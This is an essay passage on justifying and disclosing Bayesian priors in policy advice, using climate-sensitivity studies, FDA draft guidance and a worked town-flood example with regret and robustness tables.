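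In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) answer a published comment that recommended against adopting their proposal. They defend trading precision for confidence and blame the opposition on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They add that their proposal doesn't commit scientists to any one procedure for judging confidence, and that the IPCC used a version of the procedure in question in its Sixth Assessment Report. This helps to show that the proposal is practical, but it doesn't explain to a government what a distribution's place in a set means, which is what Harris asked.

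Governments may have trouble interpreting even the likelihoods. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) shows that they don't all come from the same kind of statistics. The 2013 report called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming since 1951. That judgment was based on two studies' confidence intervals, which involve no prior. The same report's probabilities for S came from Bayesian studies, and the scientists who wrote the report didn't necessarily hold the priors used in those studies.

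Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best available method. Such scores let the IPCC compare studies that use different methods, but it is harder to see what they mean for a decision. For instance, a confidence level isn't the probability of an event, so a council shouldn't put it into the expected-utility formula.

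### Possibilities without probabilities

An adviser can go further and report only what might happen. The philosopher Joel Katzav, who led the paper *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, defended this approach again in 2025. Betz's democratic argument against unjustified probabilities also supports this approach.

In the simplest version, an outcome is possible if it is consistent with everything we know. This keeps advisers from presenting a prior as a finding. It also makes them look for outcomes that a best estimate would leave out. But a list of possibilities in effect leaves the council with the set of all priors, which may not help anyone choose. For example, the council already knew that there might or might not be a flood next year.

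A defender of the approach can reply that some possibilities deserve more attention than others because scientists understand how they would come about. That seems right, and the dispute is then about how well scientists must understand an outcome before a government should act on it.

A 2016 study suggested that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might collapse and raise the sea much faster than earlier projections had indicated, and official guidance in California and elsewhere soon used it. *Responses to Community Comments*, from the open review of a paper about such guidance, argues that planners adopted the result too quickly and had to cope with "whiplash" as the science changed. It proposes that a claim should justify costly near-term action only if several independent lines of evidence give it at least medium confidence. A city shouldn't build walls against three metres of sea-level rise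 by 2100 if it probably won't need them, but it can plan how to add them later.

The glaciologist Jeremy Bassis, one of the commenters, argued that this standard could rule out too much. Modellers have very little evidence for any of their formulas for how ice breaks off into the sea, so a strict reader could reject every projection. No model had predicted the sudden break-up of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf. The reply was that the IPCC's medium-confidence projections would still meet the standard.

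New Zealand found a compromise. Its 2024 guidance recommends testing coastal plans against a sea-level rise of 1.1 metres by 2100, which comes from medium-confidence projections. It reserves the low-confidence projections for further tests of long-lived developments and of plans to move people away from the coast. The guidance keeps both sets of projections but asks planners to take the first more seriously. Officials had to rank the projections to do this, but they didn't need exact probabilities.

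### Ranges instead of incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski criticises "incredible certitude", his name for exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people have reason to believe. He often cites the US Congressional Budget Office, which has given Congress single figures for a proposed law's effect on the budget over ten years. Manski holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He wants analysts to start with weak assumptions, report the range that follows, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows it.

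Suppose fire has destroyed 20 of the town's hundred years of flood records, and the other 80 show no floods. Without any assumption about the lost years, the town could have flooded in 0 to 20% of the years. If surviving letters would have mentioned most floods, an analyst might assume there were at most two in the lost years, which narrows the range to between 0 and 2%. If she assumes the lost years were just like the others, the answer is exactly 0%. She doesn't need a prior for any of these steps. The council can see which assumption produces the precise figure and decide whether to accept that assumption.

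These ranges describe the past, but the council has to decide about next year, so it needs a further assumption to link the two and a rule for acting on a range. Manski, who applied his argument to climate planning in 2026, has often used a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done. Under this rule, the council picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The following table applies the rule to the flood example, again in millions of dollars a year.

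| Option | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 38 | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Raise embankments | 9 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Build barrier | 0 | 15 | 50 | 50 |

Under this rule, the council raises the embankments, and the barrier that maximin favoured ranks last. Both rules are defensible and use the same priors and costs, so an adviser who reports only one rule's recommendation can influence the decision as much as one who picks a prior. But unlike the choice of a prior, the choice between caution and avoiding regret depends on what the council wants, so the council can make it without knowing anything about rivers.

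### Starting from the decision

The methods so far all begin by describing the uncertainty. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend beginning with the available policies and asking what could make each one fail. They think the usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", can cause problems when experts disagree, partly because decision-makers tend to believe the probabilities that suit their values and priorities.

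Their alternative is robust decision making. Analysts first list the policies a government could adopt. They then use a computer to generate many plausible futures, each with different assumptions about how the world works, and calculate how every policy does in each one. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of the futures, and for what the futures where it fails have in common. They may then be able to add a cheap hedge against those failures. They ask how probable the remaining failures are only at the end, when the government is ready to choose.

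Lempert and his colleague Michael Schlesinger applied this to cutting emissions in an earlier study. They found that the best near-term choice depended mainly on the chance of very large climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, and that most other uncertainties hardly mattered. They could then report how probable these two conditions would have to be before a government should switch from the robust strategy to another.

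An adviser can do the same by hand for the flood example. Doing nothing is cheapest if the annual chance of a flood is below 0.4%, embankments are cheapest between 0.4% and 0.8%, and the barrier is cheapest above 0.8%. If the adviser takes the costs as given, they can calculate and report these thresholds without choosing a prior. The council then needs to know only which of these three ranges the chance falls in, not its exact value.

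Governments have used such methods for real decisions. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues describe how the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to find ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable. Planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands use a related method, adaptive pathways, against floods. They work out when a measure will stop being good enough, for instance once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, and prepare the next measure in time. This lets them postpone expensive works until they see signs that the works are needed. The method works well for the sea, which rises gradually, but helps less against a danger that may give no sign before disaster strikes.

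### Does the same judgement come back?

Someone still has to choose which futures to include, and that choice can decide the answer much as a prior can. Suppose the adviser calls an option acceptable if it costs at most $20 million a year more than the best one. She tests the three options on futures spread evenly over a range of flood probabilities. The table shows the share of these futures in which each option is acceptable, for two ranges.

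| Option | Futures from 0 to 1.2% | Futures from 0 to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 67% | 40% |
| Raise embankments | 100% | 60% |
| Build barrier | 67% | 80% |

The embankments look like the only robust choice with the narrower range, but the barrier does best with the wider one, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river. By spreading the futures evenly and counting them, the adviser has in effect put a flat prior on the flood probability, and she chose where to cut it off. Climate scientists had the same problem with the flat prior on S.

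Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach needs subjective judgements about which models, ranges and policies to consider, and that it is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. They defend it as more useful, partly because it changes what analysts are trying to achieve. Analysts who want to predict the future are tempted to understate their uncertainty, whereas those looking for a plan's weaknesses have a reason to consider more futures, and a critic can help by naming one they left out.

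They also warn against reading probabilities into computer-generated futures. An adviser who follows this warning would replace the percentages in the table with limits on the chance of a flood: doing nothing is unacceptable above 0.8%, embankments are unacceptable above 1.2%, and the barrier is unacceptable below 0.4%. These limits are the same whichever range she tests. They depend on the $20 million tolerance, but the council can set that itself.

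This is a good answer, though it covers only the futures and options that someone thought of. If the embankments could collapse in a large flood, the figures for them are wrong. The council must also judge how likely a flood is. If it chooses embankments, it is betting that the chance is at most 1.2%, and a century without floods can't prove that. But people who disagree about the exact probability can often agree on a bet this broad, and all three flood priors support this one.

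Agreement is harder to reach when there is no middle option. Lempert and colleagues say that predict-then-act is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. The council could raise its embankments, but Brookhaven's physicists had to decide whether to switch on the collider. They had no cheap measure that would have limited the damage if strangelets had started to consume the Earth, so the decision depended on whether the chance of disaster was low enough, and people with different priors could disagree about that.

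## How should a prior be justified and disclosed when advice uses one?

Brookhaven's physicists had to judge how likely a disaster was, and many advisers are in the same position. An adviser who relies on a prior can still give reasons for it that other people can check, and show how much her conclusion depends on it. This lets a government decide whether to accept her judgement, though it doesn't make her conclusion a scientific finding.

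### What counts as a reason

Physical knowledge is a good reason for a prior. The flat prior in the flood example gives an even chance that the river floods in more than half of all years, and people would be unlikely to have built a town beside such a river. Such knowledge rules out extreme values but helps less in choosing between an annual risk of 0.1% and one of 0.5%.

Earlier data can also justify a prior, as long as the adviser doesn't count them again as evidence. Suppose she starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and updates on the century without floods, which gives an estimate of 0.50%. If she then uses this result as her prior and updates on the same century again, her estimate halves to 0.25%, even though she has no new data.

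The hydrologist who drew on 500 years of records from similar rivers had a documented reference class, a stated set of comparable cases. Her prior is sound only if she selected the rivers well. If she looked at twenty rivers and kept the five that flooded least, the council needs to know that.

An adviser with none of these can follow a convention fixed before anyone knew the results, such as using Beta(0.5, 0.5) for every river in the country. This stops her from picking a prior to suit a particular town, but it doesn't make the prior reasonable. The IPCC's flat prior on climate sensitivity was also a convention, and it roughly quadrupled one study's upper limit.

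### What an American drug regulator recommends

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, published draft guidance called *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The FDA invited comments by March 13 and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. The recommendations don't bind companies, but they show in detail how a regulator wants people to defend a prior.

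A company testing a drug should write the full prior into the trial's protocol and justify it before the trial begins. If the prior draws on earlier studies, the company should set its rules for including them before it searches, consider evidence that the drug doesn't work, and explain why it left any study out. It should also simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted the prior. After the trial, it should report the results under other reasonable priors as well as its own.

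The FDA has accepted some analyses of this kind. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, which prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infections of the gut, after a trial whose main analysis incorporated data from an earlier, smaller trial.

A prior built from borrowed data can easily decide the result. Suppose a company wants to show that a drug already tested in adults also works in children. If it uses the adult results as its prior at full strength, it may meet the standard for success before treating any children. The FDA therefore expects companies to discount such data. One method gives each adult's result a fraction of the weight of a child's, and another automatically reduces the adults' influence if the children's results look different. Someone still has to choose the fraction, or how quickly the influence declines as the results diverge.

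The FDA also suggests reporting a prior's "effective sample size", the number of patients whose data would carry as much information. This is useful in most trials, but it would mislead the town council, because the prior would count as only one or two years of imaginary data even though the council's estimate depends on it. The council would learn more from seeing the estimate under several priors.

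The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, objected that the draft could discourage companies from using noninformative priors, which are meant to add no outside information. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* quotes PhRMA's argument that such priors contain less to justify and check. This argument is fair when a trial has plenty of data, and the FDA already expects more justification for informative priors. But the FDA also warns that a noninformative prior can strongly affect an estimate when the data contain little information about the quantity being estimated, as in the flood example.

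Approving a drug is much easier than judging the risk of a catastrophe. A company can fix its prior before the trial, which then produces data that may outweigh it. If the results are unclear, the company can recruit more patients. Because the FDA judges many drugs, it can also limit how often ineffective ones would pass, usually to 2.5%. Even so, the FDA acknowledges that when a trial doesn't use such a limit, the accuracy of its conclusion depends strongly on the prior.

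The flood adviser already knows about the quiet century when she chooses her prior, so she can't prove that it didn't influence her choice. She also can't get another thousand years of records to test the prior against. A national agency could help with the first problem by fixing one prior for all towns before anyone works out which of them would get a barrier, but it could do little about the lack of records. If the danger is human extinction, only the extinction itself would show that the prior was too low.

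### Showing how much the prior matters

The adviser can report the likelihood separately, so that readers can combine it with their own priors. For the flood records, she might say that the chance of a century without floods is 90% if the annual risk is 0.1%, 61% if it is 0.5% and 5% if it is 3%. A councillor can see from this that the records are strong evidence against a 3% risk but do little to distinguish between the other two.

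Few councillors will do the multiplication, so the adviser should also show the conclusion under several priors, as Sherwood and colleagues did for climate sensitivity. If the priors she chooses all lean the same way, the conclusion will look firmer than it is.

Medical statisticians have a good way to choose a prior. In 1994 David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar recommended analysing clinical trials with both a sceptical prior, which gives a large benefit a low probability, and an enthusiastic prior, which is centred on a large benefit. Suppose researchers hope that a drug will produce 10 extra recoveries per 100 patients. The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on no benefit, with a 5% chance of 10 or more extra recoveries. The enthusiastic prior is centred on 10 extra recoveries, with a 5% chance that the drug has no benefit or does harm.

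Halfway through, the trial shows 8 extra recoveries per 100, with a standard error of 4. The probability that the drug helps is 97.7% under a flat prior, 95.3% under the sceptical prior and 99.5% under the enthusiastic prior. If the researchers have agreed to stop early at 97.5%, they could announce success under the flat prior but would have to continue under the sceptical one, which guards against stopping because of a chance early result. If the trial instead showed one fewer recovery per 100 with the drug than without it, the probability of a benefit would be 40% under the flat prior and 76% under the enthusiastic one, so it would be too early to give up on the drug. The FDA says that sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development, but that companies could consider them, for instance when several similar drugs have failed.

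An adviser can likewise test her recommendation with a prior that leans against it, as Annan and Hargreaves did with their upper limit for S. But when the record contains no events, a sceptic can always choose a prior low enough to reject the recommendation, so it is useful to ask how low that prior would have to be.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

McDermott (2021), in *Skeptic priors and climate consensus*, asked this about people who doubt that humans are warming the planet. He invented four sceptics and gave each a prior for the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. "Lukewarmers" expect 1°C and "deniers" expect none, with a moderate and a very confident version of each. He then updated the priors on climate data from 1866 to 2005 and used an economic model to estimate the harm from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide.

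| Prior | 95% range before the data | Estimate after the data | Average harm per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninformative | very wide | 1.6°C | $99 |
| Moderate lukewarmer | 0.5 to 1.5°C | 1.5°C | $85 |
| Strong lukewarmer | 0.9 to 1.1°C | 1.3°C | $51 |
| Moderate denier | −0.5 to 0.5°C | 1.5°C | $82 |
| Strong denier | −0.1 to 0.1°C | 0.3°C | $1 |

The moderate denier ends up closer to the mainstream than the strong lukewarmer, so how confident someone is at the start matters more here than their starting estimate. Someone could conclude from these data that emissions do almost no harm only if they were nearly certain beforehand that doubling carbon dioxide would change the temperature by less than about 0.13°C. A minister needs no statistics to judge whether that starting belief is sensible.

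The result also depends on the likelihood. When McDermott allowed for errors in the data on what has been heating the planet, the 95% range under the noninformative prior widened from 1.4–1.8°C to 0.9–2.6°C. Weaker evidence gives a sceptic's prior more influence. Also, real sceptics have lived through some of the warming in the data, so their present opinions aren't priors in the strict sense.

Ikefuji and Magnus (2020), in *The perception of climate sensitivity*, tried to work backwards from a real body's published conclusions. If the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, an outsider who knows the evidence and the conclusion can calculate the prior:

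1/σ₁² = 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₀²

b₁ = (σ₀²b₂ − σ₂²b₀) / (σ₀² − σ₂²)

Here b is the centre of each curve and σ is its standard deviation. The subscripts 0, 1 and 2 refer to the evidence, the prior and the conclusion. Ikefuji and Magnus applied this to the logarithm of S, using the range in the IPCC's 2013 report as the conclusion and 15 studies it mentioned as the evidence. In their preferred version, the IPCC's implied prior had a median of 3.2°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 12°C. They inferred that the IPCC's scientists had thought disaster much more likely than the IPCC's previous report suggested.

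The calculation has a serious weakness. Evidence and a prior should together give a narrower curve than either does alone, so σ₂ has to be smaller than σ₀. But the IPCC's σ₂ was about 0.53, and combining the 15 studies in the usual way would make σ₀ less than 0.08, so no prior could produce the IPCC's curve. Ikefuji and Magnus reasoned that the studies understated their errors, and tried values of σ₀ from 0.6 to 0.8 with four values of b₀. The median of the implied prior ranged from 2.6 to 7.6°C, so their assumptions about the evidence largely determined the prior they attributed to the IPCC.

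They admit that the IPCC may not reason this way. Its scientists may have widened the range because they distrusted the studies, which is a judgement about the likelihood and not a prior. An outsider can recover a prior reliably only if the adviser has also published her likelihood.

### How policymakers respond to a forecast

Disclosure helps only if the people who receive the advice can use what is disclosed. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Each gave probabilities that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or above 4°C. The researchers then showed them 30 climate models' projections for one emissions path and asked for new probabilities assuming that path.

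About 19% of the policymakers gave almost exactly the models' forecast and 61% moved towards it, but on average their new answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Business students who had prepared for a mock negotiation began with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecast.

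This may have been rational, since someone who knows the models are disputed may reasonably give them less weight. But only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the others' answers. An adviser can't expect policymakers like these to apply Bayes' rule to a likelihood curve.

How the researchers presented the forecast also mattered. Some policymakers saw only the average and the range containing 90% of the projections, while others also saw a dot for every model. The dots brought the policymakers' answers closer to the forecast, except for warming above 4°C, but made no significant difference to the students' answers. This is some evidence for showing individual results as well as a summary. The experiment didn't test what happens when an adviser discloses a prior.

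How much people change their minds in response to evidence also depends on whether they trust its source. In one of McDermott's examples, Bob gives high climate sensitivity a 40% chance, and thinks there is an 89% chance that the IPCC would report high sensitivity even if it were low. When the IPCC does report it, his estimate rises only to 43%. Christie starts at 10% but puts the chance of such a false report at 5%, so her estimate rises to 69%. Similarly, a government that suspects its adviser of choosing a prior to get a particular answer may ignore good evidence along with the prior.

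Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, modelled a policymaker who trusts the IPCC and updates correctly, but starts with a lower estimate of S. In the model, her willingness to pay to prevent climate change rises with the average of S², which is the square of the mean plus the variance, so for a given mean, a wider range of possible values makes her willing to pay more.

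| Policymaker's position | Mean of S | Average of S² |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading a report | 2.0°C | 8.0 |
| Adopts the 2013 report's range | 3.2°C | 14.2 |
| Adopts the 2021 report's range | 3.3°C | 11.5 |
| Updates on the 2013 report | 2.5°C | 7.6 |
| Updates on the 2021 report | 3.1°C | 10.1 |

If she adopts the IPCC's range, the 2013 report gives her more reason to act because it is less certain. If she instead updates her own prior, the 2013 report raises the warming she expects but makes her slightly less willing to pay, because she also becomes less worried about extreme values. In this case, only the 2021 report makes her more willing to pay. The same report can therefore push two attentive readers in opposite directions, depending on whether they adopt its range or use it to update their own priors.

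The model assumes that the errors in her prior are independent of those in the report, which is doubtful for anyone who has followed climate news. In the model, she also treats the IPCC's conclusion as new evidence, although it already includes the judgements of the scientists who wrote it. An adviser who publishes only a posterior makes this kind of mistake more likely.

### A disclosure statement for the flood example

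Suppose the council is considering a flood scheme that costs $30 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion flood. The scheme pays only if the annual risk is above 0.3%. With no floods in 100 years and a prior of the form Beta(a, 1 − a), the estimated risk is a/101, so the scheme is justified only if *a* exceeds about 0.30. The adviser might write:

> The town's records show no floods in 100 years. An annual risk of 3% or more is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from the records whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 0.5%. The scheme is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.3%. I estimate the risk at 0.5%, so I recommend the scheme, but the records alone do not support that recommendation. I used a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which contains no information about this river. Among priors of the form Beta(*a*, 1 − *a*), only those with *a* above about 0.30 lead to an estimate high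 enough to justify the scheme. A colleague who used *a* = 0.1 would estimate the risk at 0.1% and advise against it.

This is honest, and the council can see where to disagree. It still leaves a good deal hidden. In a prior of this form, *a* is also the risk that the adviser assumed before seeing any records. A councillor who learned this might conclude that the scheme makes sense only to someone who began by expecting a flood in about three years out of ten, which sounds absurd. But the figure is so high only because these priors count for a single imaginary year. A prior with more weight can start much lower and still favour the scheme:

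| Imaginary years in the prior | Initial annual risk needed to favour the scheme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.36% |

The adviser considers only priors worth one year. That choice affects the answer as much as *a* does, and she gives no reason for it in her statement.

The statement also assumes that the archive is complete and that the risk has been constant for a century, although new buildings upstream could have raised it. The 0.3% threshold depends on the estimate of damage. If a flood would cost $20 billion, the scheme would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.15%, and *a* would need to exceed only about 0.15. The council also cannot tell whether the adviser tried several priors before settling on this one. She could address most of these points in a few sentences, but the council would have to take her word about the other priors unless she had registered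 her method before seeing the records.

Few councillors will have an opinion about whether *a* should be above 0.30. If the adviser has the hydrologist's records of 5 floods in 500 years on similar rivers, she can ask them an easier question, which is how much a year on those rivers should count compared with a year on the town's own. If the years count equally, the combined records give a risk of 0.83%. If each year on another river counts as a tenth of a year on the town's, the risk is 0.33%. The scheme pays as long as the fraction is more than about a twelfth. Hydrologists can debate the fraction by comparing the rivers' rainfall, slopes and soils. An adviser on colliders or artificial intelligence has no similar cases to compare.
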